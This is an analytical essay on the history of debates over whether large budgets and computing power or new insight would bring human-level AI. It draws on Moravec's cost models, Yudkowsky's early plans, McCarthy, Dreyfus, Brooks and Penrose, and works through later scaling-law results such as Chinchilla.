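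He also had a more general reason for patience. Spending twice as much on a computer in a given year buys about twice the power, but the power a fixed sum buys grows exponentially over time. He preferred working towards AI around 2020 to campaigning for a "wildly expensive crash project" that might bring it a few years sooner. If household robots became a mass market, as he hoped, private investment would far exceed any government programme anyway.

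### Four ways to spend the same budget

A few weeks before Villa wrote, Moravec had worked out how many years money could save. Hanson had asked whether Moravec's theory implied that AI would advance faster if somebody fired most researchers and gave their computers to the rest. Moravec answered that giving 99% of laboratories' equipment to the remaining 1% would make each computer a hundred times as powerful, equivalent to about seven years of progress, but that the political reaction would probably cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that by Moravec's logic AI would still advance faster, because the remaining 1% would have ten times their old computing power, equivalent to a little over three years of progress.

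Moravec then sketched a simple model in which a researcher and a basic workstation with full support each cost $100,000 a year. The workstation runs at 100 MIPS in year 1, and a machine needs 100 million MIPS to match a human. Computing power is proportional to spending, and its price halves every year. The workstation therefore has to become a million times faster to match a human, which takes about twenty doublings, or about twenty years.

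In his first scenario, 1,000 researchers each have a basic workstation, at a total cost of $200 million a year. In the others, he fires some of them and gives their computing money to those who remain.

| Researchers | Computing power for each | Yearly cost | Human-level AI | Researcher-years of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 workstation | $200 million | Year 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 workstations | $150 million | Year 19 | 9,500 |
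| 125 | 8 workstations | $112.5 million | Year 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100 workstations | $101 million | Year 14 | 140 |

The dates are Moravec's, and the researcher-years and the smaller teams' costs follow from his assumptions. He pooled the computers but left the saved salaries unspent, so the smaller teams cost less than the original $200 million. If each team spent the full amount, the 500 researchers would have three workstations' worth of power each, the 125 would have fifteen, and the 10 would have 199. Their machines would be ready in about years 18.4, 16.1 and 12.4. These dates are at most about a year and a half earlier than his, and part of the difference for the team of ten arises because he rounded 13.4 up to 14.

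A general rule follows from his assumptions. Suppose that the price of computing halves every *D* years and that a buyer can afford the necessary machine in year *T*. With *B* times the budget, he can afford it when the price is still *B* times as high. The price takes *D* × log<sub>2</sub>*B* years to fall by a factor of *B*, so that is how much time the larger budget saves:

years saved = *D* × log<sub>2</sub>*B*

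Each doubling of the budget saves the time it takes for the price of computing to halve. If prices halve every year, ten times the money saves 3.3 years, a thousand times saves 10, and a million times saves 20. If prices halve every two years, the same budgets save twice as much time. A crash project therefore gains most when computers improve slowly, but in the late 1990s Moravec thought they were improving very fast.

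Moravec did not try a larger budget, but the rule can be extended to one. A single machine costing $1 billion a year has 10,000 times the power of a basic workstation. Since log<sub>2</sub>10,000 is 13.3, it reaches human level about thirteen years sooner, around year 7 or 8, depending on whether the first price cut comes at the beginning or the end of year 1. Most of that saving comes from pooling money in one machine. The 1,000 researchers already spend $100 million a year on computers, and pooling it would bring the date forward to about year 10. The extra $900 million a year saves only another 3.3 years.

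The model's prices were round numbers for the sake of argument, and they were much higher than the supercomputer prices in Moravec's own paper. In the model, 100 million MIPS in year 1 would cost $100 billion a year. At the price of the machines that caught Villa's attention, the same power would cost less than $1 billion to buy. If the processors could work together efficiently and Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was right, a billion-dollar project in 1998 could have bought enough hardware immediately, and its success would have depended entirely on whether anyone could write the program.

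### Whether ten people are enough

Moravec did not believe his last scenario, because he thought ten researchers could not carry out enough trial and error in fourteen years, however good their computers. Many contributions depend on luck, he wrote, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets." He estimated that information technology was retracing the evolution of nervous systems about ten million times as fast as nature had, and he credited this speed to the small contributions of hundreds of thousands of workers.

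Going by the researcher-years in the table, if AI takes 20,000 years of individual work regardless of the hardware, each of the ten would have to do the work of more than 140 people. Faster computers would make up some of the difference, because they could cut a month-long experiment to a few hours, but they wouldn't shorten the time people spend deciding what to try next.

Hanson replied that this was only the start of a model, and that Moravec also needed to specify how many trials the job would take, what each would cost, and how the number of trials would vary with the number of researchers. A production function would be better still. It would give the number of successful trials per year for any combination of researchers and MIPS. With that function and a forecast of hardware prices, one could calculate the best research plan for any budget. Economists have since tried to estimate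 functions of this kind for AI research.

Hanson also noted that if researchers did not get in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop research at once, wait until the hardware was cheap enough, and then hire millions of researchers. If this sounds absurd, it is probably because researchers have to build on each other's results, so a million of them cannot do in a week what a thousand do in twenty years.

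Moravec's objection is stronger against a small team than against a large budget. He had to fire people to pay for computers because he kept spending within its original limit. A project with $1 billion a year for computing could hire 3,000 researchers for another $300 million a year. Over seven years they would put in 21,000 researcher-years, slightly more than his original 1,000 would in twenty. In the first year, each researcher's share of the machine would still be more than three times as powerful as a basic workstation. Whether they could do twenty years' work in seven depends on how much of it must be done in sequence, and neither Moravec nor Hanson had any data on that.

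### Yudkowsky's price

The figure of $1 billion to $100 billion came from a plan for solar power. In July 1998 a member of the Extropians list described self-replicating robots that would cover a desert with solar panels, at a cost he remembered as somewhere in that range. That autumn another member, Jeff Davis, returned to the idea. In a passage that den Otter (1998) quoted in his reply, Davis suggested converting such a manufacturing base to produce computers, which might provide enough computing power to create a first generation of machine intelligence. This is a very pure form of brute force, because Davis, as quoted, specifies the factories but not the program.

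Eliezer Yudkowsky, a programmer who wanted to build a self-improving AI, replied jokingly in a post of 2 November 1998. He wrote that he could build a transhuman intelligence, meaning one smarter than any human, "for the same estimated price." He compared the estimate of "Between $1G and $100G" (G means billion) to a contractor's promise to remodel a basement in two weeks, which always takes six months. He might have believed an estimate of $400 billion.

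Yudkowsky was making fun of people who estimate the cost of the singularity, although out of context his post looks like a claim that $1 billion could buy it. But he did not entirely disown his own figure. Leitl asked how he would do it for about $1 billion, and on what schedule, given the "mythical man-month". This is the software engineer Fred Brooks's name for the mistaken belief that more programmers always finish a job proportionately sooner. Leitl also objected to the words "I could build", because anyone running a project that size would be more of an administrator than a builder.

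Yudkowsky replied that he had heard no schedule from the people with the robots either. In the same post he called his price a "Pure Intuitive figure", based on how many programmers and how much time he thought it would take to carry out the design in his essay *Coding a Transhuman AI*. Villa and Moravec had instead worked out their figures from an estimate of the brain's computing power and the price of a computer.

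### The Plan to Singularity

A year later, Yudkowsky (1999) published a detailed proposal, *The Plan to Singularity*, in which he set 2010 as the target for smarter-than-human AI and said 2005 would be better. These dates were deadlines because he expected nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, by about 2010 and wanted AI to arrive first. He feared that a war fought with nanotechnology could destroy all life on Earth. In a September 1999 post, he had guessed that AI would arrive in 2020 if he was not running things, so the plan had to bring it forward by ten to fifteen years.

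This is an answer to Moravec's case for waiting. Moravec saw little reason to spend a great deal to save a few years, but to someone who thinks a catastrophe is coming in the meantime, those years are worth almost any price. So Yudkowsky compared technologies by how easily investment could accelerate them. He thought AI was relatively easy to speed up, but that uploading (copying a particular human mind into a computer) was so much harder that no effort was likely to achieve it before nanotechnology arrived.

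Yudkowsky planned to build a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a human but able to redesign itself and use each improvement to make the next. Villa's bootstrapping, by contrast, begins once a machine has passed human level. Yudkowsky expected the program to pass quickly through the human range, because once it could program as well as a human, it would immediately apply that ability to its own design.

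For the organization behind the project, he gave rough levels of funding, which he described as guesses even to the nearest factor of ten:

| Funding | What Yudkowsky expected it to support |
|---|---|
| $1,000 to $12,000 | A legal non-profit that can accept donations |
| About $100,000 to $1 million | One or two projects, with at least two full-time programmers |
| About $10 million | Full development teams, paid writers, and perhaps a minimal start on the seed AI |
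| About $100 million to $1 billion or more | Enough to reach the singularity, perhaps before the nanotechnology deadline |

He wanted about $100,000 to start, with $300,000 available to keep the work going for at least three years. Computer time was a small part of the cost. If the hardware in the organization's basement was too weak, he hoped to rent the best supercomputer for a few days at a couple of million dollars. If that was not enough either, the researchers would keep working until a better one became available. He noted that supercomputers increasingly consisted of thousands of ordinary processors wired together, so their price depended on the mass market for desktop machines. A private project could rent these supercomputers but could hardly replace the market that supplied their processors.

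Yudkowsky wrote that the seed AI would need a tremendous amount of original and brilliant design, and he rejected the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would produce a mind. He considered the seed AI too complex for any single project with realistic funding. He repeated John McCarthy's quip that AI needed several great physicists and a fraction of a Manhattan Project, and said that building a transhuman AI would take more genius than any breakthrough in history had.

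His solution was to get much of the routine labour for free. He would publish a new programming language, Flare, and a general framework for AI programs, Aicore, and let volunteers improve them. Companies would adopt the software because it made programming cheaper, and an industry would grow up to improve it further for profit. The seed AI project would then draw on the industry's code and experience. In April 1999, a member of the list had replied to him with similar advice, suggesting that he attract money by breaking the project into steps that were each profitable.

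The schedule was very tight even on its own assumptions. Yudkowsky did not expect many users for the first four years, and he admitted that this made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". That left six years for everything else. He had no finished design for Flare or Aicore, and he called all his development times wild guesses. The plan therefore offers little evidence that a crash project would have worked, though it is good evidence of what an enthusiast thought one required.

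Brute force was the plan's fallback. If nanotechnology came first, it would soon provide enormously powerful computers, and Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI designed in advance to run on them. The program would compensate for its lack of intelligence by searching far more possibilities. He took encouragement from Deep Blue, which he believed had examined two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two. Moravec put the machine's speed at a tenth of that. Yudkowsky left open whether this method could reach human intelligence, but thought the history of evolution made it worth trying.

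His cost estimates fell as he became more confident in his design. He helped set up the Singularity Institute in July 2000. According to a note added to the plan, much of it had become obsolete. A better understanding of seed AI might allow a private team to build one with fewer resources, without creating an industry first. The original strategy would remain available if the problem proved harder than he hoped.

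In *The Brin/Kelly challenge*, Yudkowsky (2000) answered Kevin Kelly's question about how to do the most good with $1 billion in five years. He would spend as much as possible on AI, then on the other parts of his plan, and expected to have money left over. Yet seventeen months earlier he had half seriously estimated that the same machine would cost $1 billion or more. He now thought that giving more money to causes that already had plenty was a form of brute force, and that a single project could change the world only with substantially more money or intelligence than anyone had tried before.

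## The 1990s case that insight must come first

Many AI researchers and philosophers rejected the forecasts based on computing power. They thought somebody would have to understand intelligence better before building a machine to match it, but their reasons differed in ways that matter for a crash project. Perhaps no amount of computing can produce human-level AI without new insight. Perhaps enough computing would do it, and insight would only reduce the amount needed. Or perhaps brute force would work, but its builders wouldn't understand what they had built. The claim that a large budget could reach the singularity fails outright only in the first case.

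### McCarthy's formula

John McCarthy, who had told Moravec in 1976 that even a billion times the processing power might not be enough, summed up AI's needs in a joke. In the fullest version, which Guillén Torres dates to 1978 in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, AI needed 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and the funding of 0.3 Manhattan Projects. Markoff (2011), in a New York Times obituary, gives the figures as 1.8 Einsteins and a tenth of the Manhattan Project's resources. Neither writer cites a source. McCarthy probably told the joke more than once and changed the numbers.

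His own writing from 1978 is better evidence of what he meant. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a draft encyclopedia article, McCarthy (1978) wrote that existing programs had no general view of the world or of actions and events. He thought that without a breakthrough on this problem, human-level intelligence was far off except in narrow fields. That April he sent a letter from the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (1978) about how a foundation might support research. He thought AI's most important need was more basic research, and he suggested three-year fellowships for young scientists. He also wanted more departments to have computers, but these were no longer a great expense. An excellent machine now cost $200,000, while a suitable one had cost over $1 million ten years earlier.

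McCarthy expected AI to be expensive. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, so his figure of 0.3 Manhattan Projects comes to $600 million in wartime dollars, or a little over $2 billion at 1978 prices. But the project began after physicists had discovered nuclear fission, and its money paid for turning that discovery into a weapon. McCarthy thought AI still lacked its basic discovery, and a funder cannot guarantee that someone like Einstein will come along to make it.

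McCarthy held to this view for decades. McCarthy (1989) wrote in *The Logic and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* that human-level AI still required major conceptual advances. In a set of slides, McCarthy (2004) asked whether another factor of 1,000 in computer speed, bigger neural networks, or more hand-written facts in the common-sense database Cyc would be enough, and answered no. He often said that human-level AI might take 5 years or 500, according to the Los Angeles Times' *John McCarthy dies at 84; the father of artificial intelligence* (2011).

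The slides include a puzzle that shows why he thought speed was not enough. Someone has to find the height of a building using a barometer. The textbook method is to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom. One can also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. There is no limit to the facts that might help. A program that searches through methods its programmer listed will finish sooner on a faster computer, but it will never find a method that isn't on the list, such as bargaining with the janitor.

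This argument is good against programs with a fixed stock of concepts but much weaker against programs that learn. McCarthy conceded that a learning or evolutionary system might reach human level without anybody understanding how. His flat "no" to bigger neural networks now looks wrong. Companies have since built language models that handle a great deal of common sense, largely by enlarging such networks, although they also used designs that did not exist in 2004.

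### Racing fruit flies

A month after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997) complained that chess programmers had concentrated on winning tournaments at the expense of science. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the Drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) explains the idea behind the comparison, which was that a simple and familiar system can teach researchers about more complex ones. McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding flies to race: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

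He described three things that human players do and that the leading programs did not:

- People consider only the promising moves. Early programs did the same, but they sometimes threw out good moves, and around 1969 programmers got better results by having the computer examine every move.
- People can reject a move because it resembles one that failed in a similar position. An early Soviet program could do this. Its successors rejected the same moves millions of times over.
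- People divide the board into regions, analyse each one, and then consider how they interact. Programs treated the position as a whole.

McCarthy asked readers to imagine chess on a board four times as wide, which he thought people would play almost as well as ordinary chess. A rough calculation shows how much dividing the board into regions could reduce the search. Suppose there are four regions with 40 possible moves in each. Looking *d* half-moves ahead in each region separately means examining 4 × 40<sup>*d*</sup> sequences. Searching the board as a whole means examining 160<sup>*d*</sup>, which is 4<sup>*d*−1</sup> times as many. The ratio is 64 at four half-moves and about 67 million at fourteen.

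McCarthy's encyclopedia draft gives an example of an insight that saved this much work. A chess master wrote a program that considered seven moves, seven replies to each, and so on for four half-moves. It examined 2,401 final positions, and he had not noticed that most of them were unnecessary. Once one reply shows that a move is worse than another already examined, the program can skip the remaining replies. If it looks at the best moves first, this rule cuts the 2,401 positions to 97. At eight half-moves it cuts 5.8 million to about 4,800, so the rule helps more on a faster computer, which can search deeper. McCarthy said that every human player uses the rule, knowingly or not, and he suspected that programs still lacked other features of human play that would seem just as obvious in hindsight.

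He thought Deep Blue needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player to play at its level. Moravec estimated instead that Kasparov's brain was doing about as much computing as the machine, though neither man had a way to measure this. If Moravec was right, Kasparov was unconsciously doing a huge amount of computing, and understanding a position itself takes a lot of computing.

McCarthy wanted tournaments with strict limits on computing, perhaps one second a move on identical machines, because he was sure that champion-level play needed far less computing than Deep Blue used. Kasparov later wrote that a smartphone app can be stronger than Deep Blue. That partly supports McCarthy, but phones also have much faster processors than the computers of 1997.

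Go was a harder test. McCarthy argued that a Go program would have to select promising moves, because a position can have up to 361 possible moves, and that dividing the board was "absolutely necessary". In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. It used a neural network to select promising moves, but nobody had programmed it to divide the board. The network may have learned to do something similar. If so, the program needed that mechanism, but its builders did not need to understand it. This fits the lesson that the computer scientist Richard Sutton later drew from AI's history.

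### Dreyfus and skills without rules

McCarthy hoped to express common sense in mathematical logic. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, thought this was impossible. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), an updated edition of his 1972 book, he argued that most human skill does not consist of facts and rules.

A learner driver may follow a rule about the speed at which to change gear. An experienced driver changes gear without consulting any rule and copes with hills, ice and heavy loads that the rule doesn't cover. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart had tested whether a chess master could also play well without conscious calculation. They had Julio Kaplan, an international master, play very fast games against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. Kaplan still more than held his own, which suggests that he was not consciously calculating his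 moves.

Dreyfus also argued that every rule about everyday life has exceptions. A program could have more rules to cover them, but those rules would have exceptions too. People stop this regress because they already have a sense of the situation, which comes from their bodies, needs and culture. Extra computing would let a machine apply more rules, but on this view it would never supply the background people use to judge when a rule applies.

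This is a strong objection to programs made of explicit rules, and the slow progress of such programs supports it. The objection does not rule out programs that learn from examples, because nobody has to state the rules those programs follow. Moravec agreed with Dreyfus that AI's founders had paid too much attention to conscious reasoning, but he took this as a reason to buy faster computers.

Dreyfus considered neural networks in his 1992 introduction and thought they escaped part of his criticism. He still worried that a network might generalize from its examples in ways no human would. He told a story about an army network that seemed to recognize tanks in a forest but had learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. The story may be a legend, but researchers have found real networks making the same kind of mistake. Dreyfus concluded that a network could generalize as people do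 only if it had a humanlike body and humanlike needs. Language models are evidence against this, since they learned a good deal of human judgement without bodies. But they learned it from text written by people who have bodies, so the evidence is not conclusive.

### Brooks and intelligence from the bottom up

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, also thought AI had started in the wrong place. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he pointed out that evolution took more than three billion years to get from single cells to insects, and only a few hundred million more to get to people, who began writing about 5,000 years ago. He inferred that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can perceive its surroundings and act in them.

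Most AI programs skipped the work of recognizing objects and what they could be used for. A researcher might tell a program that a person can sit on a chair, or stand on it to reach a banana. But real chairs come in many shapes and appear among thousands of other details. Most of the problem is working out that a particular object is something to stand on. The researcher has already solved that part before the program starts, so a faster computer would only speed up the easy part that is left.

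Brooks built his robots in layers. The lowest layer steered the robot away from obstacles, the next made it wander, and another made it head for distant places. Each layer connected sensors to motors directly and could override the ones below it. The robot had no central model of the world because it could look again instead. Brooks meant this when he wrote in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that the world is its own best model. One of these robots walked over rough ground on six legs, and another collected empty drink cans from offices. They ran on a few small, slow processors, which showed that a better design could replace a great deal of computing.

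However, Moravec had rated 1 MIPS as barely equal to an insect, and Brooks got roughly insect-like behaviour from weak computers, so the robots fit both theories. The test was whether the layers would together produce more intelligent behaviour, and Brooks's later attempt at a humanoid robot came nowhere near human intelligence. In a 2001 article in *Nature*, he considered why artificial creatures still fell so far short of living ones. The possible explanations he listed were badly chosen settings, models that were too simple, a lack of computing power, and some principle that nobody had yet thought of. He favoured the last. More recently, in *The Origins of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that work on AI had hardly started.

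### Penrose and the limits of computation

Roger Penrose, the physicist whose doubts Villa wanted to refute with a $40 million computer, made a more radical claim. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he argued that human understanding involves something no computer can do at any speed. He relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. In simplified form, the argument runs as follows:

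1. Suppose that a program, *P*, proves exactly those statements of arithmetic that human mathematicians can see to be true.
2. Using Gödel's method, construct a statement *G* that amounts to "*P* never proves *G*".
3. If *P* proved *G*, then *G* would be false and *P* would have proved a falsehood. So if *P* makes no mistakes, it never proves *G*, and *G* is true.
4. Mathematicians can follow this reasoning and see that *G* is true. They can therefore do something *P* cannot, which contradicts the first step.

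Since *P* could be any program, Penrose concluded that no program can match a mathematician. He suggested that the brain uses undiscovered physics, somewhere between quantum theory and gravity, that no computer can simulate. If so, brain simulation would also fail, however detailed. A different kind of device might use the same physics and think, but nobody could create a thinking machine by buying more computers.

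The weak point is the fourth step. To see that *G* is true, the mathematicians have to know that *P* makes no mistakes. A program that matched their reasoning might be too complicated for them to check. Mathematicians also make mistakes, as the logician Gottlob Frege did when he based arithmetic on axioms that turned out to contradict each other. Penrose replied that he meant what mathematicians can establish in principle, once they have corrected their errors. But Chalmers argued in 1995 that assuming we know our own reasoning to be sound leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the mind is a computer. If he is right, Penrose's contradiction is no evidence that the mind isn't a computer.

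Even if Penrose's argument succeeded, most of the budget claim would be unaffected. Penrose took Gödel's theorem as a sign that all conscious understanding is beyond computation, but his argument directly concerns only certain statements of arithmetic. A machine that could never recognize those statements as true might still design better chips and write better programs than people can, which would be enough for an intelligence explosion.

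### Yudkowsky against mysterious intelligence

Yudkowsky's 1999 plan kept brute force as a fallback, but in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008) he attacked the hope of building a mind without understanding it. He knew someone who insisted that AI would cost a quadrillion dollars, 10,000 times the highest price Yudkowsky had joked about in 1998, and would arrive as soon as anybody was willing to pay. He compared this sort of plan to hitting the problem with a really big rock.

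Yudkowsky thought these plans came from mistaking one's own ignorance for a fact about intelligence. People who do not know how intelligence works feel that it is inherently chaotic and beyond understanding. Stars, chemistry and life also seemed mysterious until scientists understood them, and then the practical work became much easier. An alchemist had no good reason to expect a recipe to produce gold, because he could not explain how it would. Yudkowsky made the same complaint about AI researchers who used logic and their rivals who used neural networks, since neither group could explain step by step how its methods would produce intelligence.

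He accepted that people could eventually get AI by brute force, either by copying the brain in enough detail or by simulating evolution on a big enough computer, though that computer might have to be the size of the Moon and simulate a quintillion planets.

In one of the replies, Hanson warned against overrating insight, because some systems are just a mass of details that people have to master. He wrote that anyone who relies on future insights should ask how often they occur and how many the job needs, and that the record so far was not encouraging. Yudkowsky answered that whether simple insights exist and whether people will find them in a reasonable time are separate questions. That is true, but someone planning a project needs to answer both.

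Another reader doubted that a simple insight had to exist, because there are only so many short programs, and intelligence might depend on a lot of fine-tuning that nobody understands. A third objected that evolution is faster than Yudkowsky supposed, because sexual reproduction speeds it up in proportion to the square root of the genome's length, or a thousandfold for a genome with a million positions. Yudkowsky replied that he had based his estimate on how long evolution took on Earth. This is a good answer, since much of that evolution already involved sex.

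Yudkowsky may have been right that the researchers of 2008 had no grounds for confidence. But neural networks later became far more capable, even though nobody could explain in advance, step by step, why they would.

### What insight would save

If insight only makes AI cheaper, a large budget can partly replace it. In Moravec's model, an idea that cuts the computing needed by some factor saves as many years as multiplying the budget by that factor. The chess rule that cuts 2,401 positions to 97 saves about 4.6 years if the price of computing halves every year. A project with 25 times the money could do without the rule.

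An insight that saves a very large amount of computing would be indispensable in practice, even though brute force could succeed without it in principle. If the only alternative were to simulate a quintillion planets instead of one, the price of computing would have to halve sixty times to make up the difference, and no budget is large enough to avoid that wait.

Understanding would also matter after a brute-force project succeeded. McCarthy wrote in 1978 that changing a program's behaviour required understanding it thoroughly, which he compared to all education being done by brain surgery. Learning programs have made it easier to change what a machine does, but their builders may still not know what it has learned, as in Dreyfus's story about the tanks. Without that knowledge, progress might stall at human level, as it might with a simulated brain.

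The builders might also not know whether their machine was safe. One reader who replied to Yudkowsky expected AI to come from a researcher with 10,000 failed programs on his hard drive, whose failures would finally give him the necessary insight. The reader advised stopping at that point to think about whether the machine would be friendly, but wondered how anyone could resist building it after failing so many times.

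## The case for scaling since 2019

Moravec had to estimate the brain's computing power before he could predict when machines would match it. Most people who have argued for scaling since 2019 skip that step. They measure how fast AI systems have improved as their builders used more computing power, and argue that the trend will continue.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that general methods that use a lot of computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge by a large margin.

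He traced this to the falling price of computing. A researcher's computer hardly changes during a single project, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the subject. This always helps at first. But far more computing becomes available soon after a typical project ends, and the built-in knowledge tends to make the program too complicated to benefit from it. Sutton gave four cases:

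- In chess, most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game. Deep Blue's massive search dismayed them, and they objected that people did not play that way.
- In Go, researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search. Programs succeeded twenty years after Deep Blue by combining large-scale search with learning from games against themselves.
- In speech recognition, the American defence agency DARPA sponsored a competition in the 1970s. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In Sutton's account they lost to statistical methods that knew less and calculated more.
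- In vision, early programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes. Modern neural networks have very few built-in assumptions and perform much better.

Moravec had used several of the same fields, and Hanson's objection applies again, because many researchers already thought computing power was the limit in those fields. Common sense has since provided the example Moravec lacked. It was a field limited by knowledge, and it improved as language models grew. The models learned from text that contained a great deal of human knowledge, but nobody had to turn that knowledge into rules.

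Sutton's argument depends on computing getting cheaper for everyone, so it favours methods that will benefit as the price falls. This is close to Moravec's own position, and it is not an argument for a crash project.

### How OpenAI arrived at billions

According to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), two of OpenAI's founders planned in late 2015 to raise $100 million for a non-profit laboratory. Elon Musk, another founder, told them to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding hopeless. The non-profit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

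Later in 2024, during Musk's lawsuit against it, OpenAI published some of the founders' emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024). OpenAI chose the emails to support its side, so they are not a complete record, but they show its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, gradually putting much more weight on computing. In February 2016, Musk wrote that he was surprised researchers were taking so long to work out concepts. Sutskever replied that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas". He added that computers might also be too slow, but nobody could tell. He thought large clusters of computers were well worth having but less important than talented people.

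By June 2017 Sutskever attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and every experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores, even for the simplest version of the game. Researchers had also recently learned to make hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs) work together on one neural network. Before that, a rich laboratory could run more experiments than a university, but not much larger ones. Moravec had met the same obstacle on the Connection Machine in 1992. Once researchers had overcome it, a rich laboratory could run much larger experiments too.

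Sutskever set out the full argument in July 2017. He wrote that the neural network, one of the earliest and simplest ideas in AI, had been right all along and had needed modern hardware. He argued that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers struggle to remember the details of longer experiments and use a bigger model when training takes less time. Hardware speed, on this account, determines which breakthroughs are possible.

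He still thought several key ideas were missing. Nobody knew how to make a system use its understanding of one thing to learn another, or how to train it to discover causes as a scientist does. But he expected researchers with enough hardware to find the right algorithms, just as physicists with a big enough particle accelerator would work out the laws of the universe. He thought AGI could ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, and his immediate request was for 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year.

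This puts him between the two camps. The email includes no calculation for the $10 billion, and Sutskever was writing to the man who might pay. He also expected somebody to solve robotics completely within three years, and nobody did. He thought AGI would probably come from programs competing in simulated worlds, whereas OpenAI's greatest success came from predicting text. Still, the large clusters proved useful for an idea that was not in his plan, which is roughly what one would expect from his argument.

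In December 2018 Musk, who had left the board, wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". In March 2019, two days before the date on Sutton's essay, *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019) announced a new company to raise the money. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would get the rest. OpenAI attributed the most dramatic AI systems to both computing power and "algorithmic innovations".

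### What ten times the computing buys

The next year, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) showed that a language model's error follows a power law in its size, its data and its training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore eliminates the same fraction of the remaining reducible error.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best way to spend a fixed amount of computing. They fitted this formula:

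*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

- *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Lower is better.
- *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network.
- *D* is the number of tokens in the training text.
- *E* is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable.

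The second term is the penalty for having a network of limited size, and the third is the penalty for training it on a limited amount of text. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the total is *C* ≈ 6*ND*. With a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on less text. Substituting *D* = *C*/6*N* into the formula and setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise:

α*A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> = β*B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

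*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters then changes in proportion to *C*<sup>(α−β)/(α+β)</sup>. If the two exponents are equal, the ratio stays the same at any budget, so a developer with ten times the computing power should make both the model and the training text about 3.2 times as large. For the same increase, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues thought the difference arose partly because the earlier experiments had used one training schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they could have been.

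To test their result, they trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took as much computing as an earlier model, Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on less than a quarter as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

The constants they published were less reliable. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots on a chart and fitted the formula again. The published constants implied using about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. Rounding caused part of the error. The original team's fitting program had also stopped too early, as one of that team's lead authors confirmed. The new fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with Chinchilla and with the original team's other two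 methods.

The last three rows of this table apply the formula to a model of Chinchilla's size and then increase its parameters and training text equally.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| *A* | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| *B* | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.3658 |
| Loss at Chinchilla's size | 1.94 | 1.97 |
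| Loss with 10 times the computing | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| Loss with 100 times the computing | 1.81 | 1.89 |

With the newer constants, ten times the computing lowers the loss by about 0.05, which is less than 3% of the total but about a third of what training could still remove. The next tenfold increase removes about a third of what is left, so it costs ten times as much for a smaller gain.

The formula becomes less reliable the further it is extrapolated from the models used to fit it. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight curve in their results, so projections from very small models differed from those based on larger ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the difference in computing between the fitted models and the predicted model grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory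 of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local descriptions of particular experiments. They are useful for planning the next training run but do not guarantee what a run a million times larger would achieve.

### From loss to ability

A 3% improvement in loss is small for each token but accumulates over a long text. A loss of 1.97 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.2 equally likely tokens. Ten times the computing reduces that number to 6.8. The improved model would give a typical passage of 1,000 tokens about 10<sup>23</sup> times the probability that the original gave it.

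The average also doesn't show which predictions improved. A model could lower its loss by learning trivia, and it could gain an important ability while its loss hardly changes. For example, a model that learns to multiply can complete "37 × 24 =" correctly, but such problems make up a tiny part of ordinary text.

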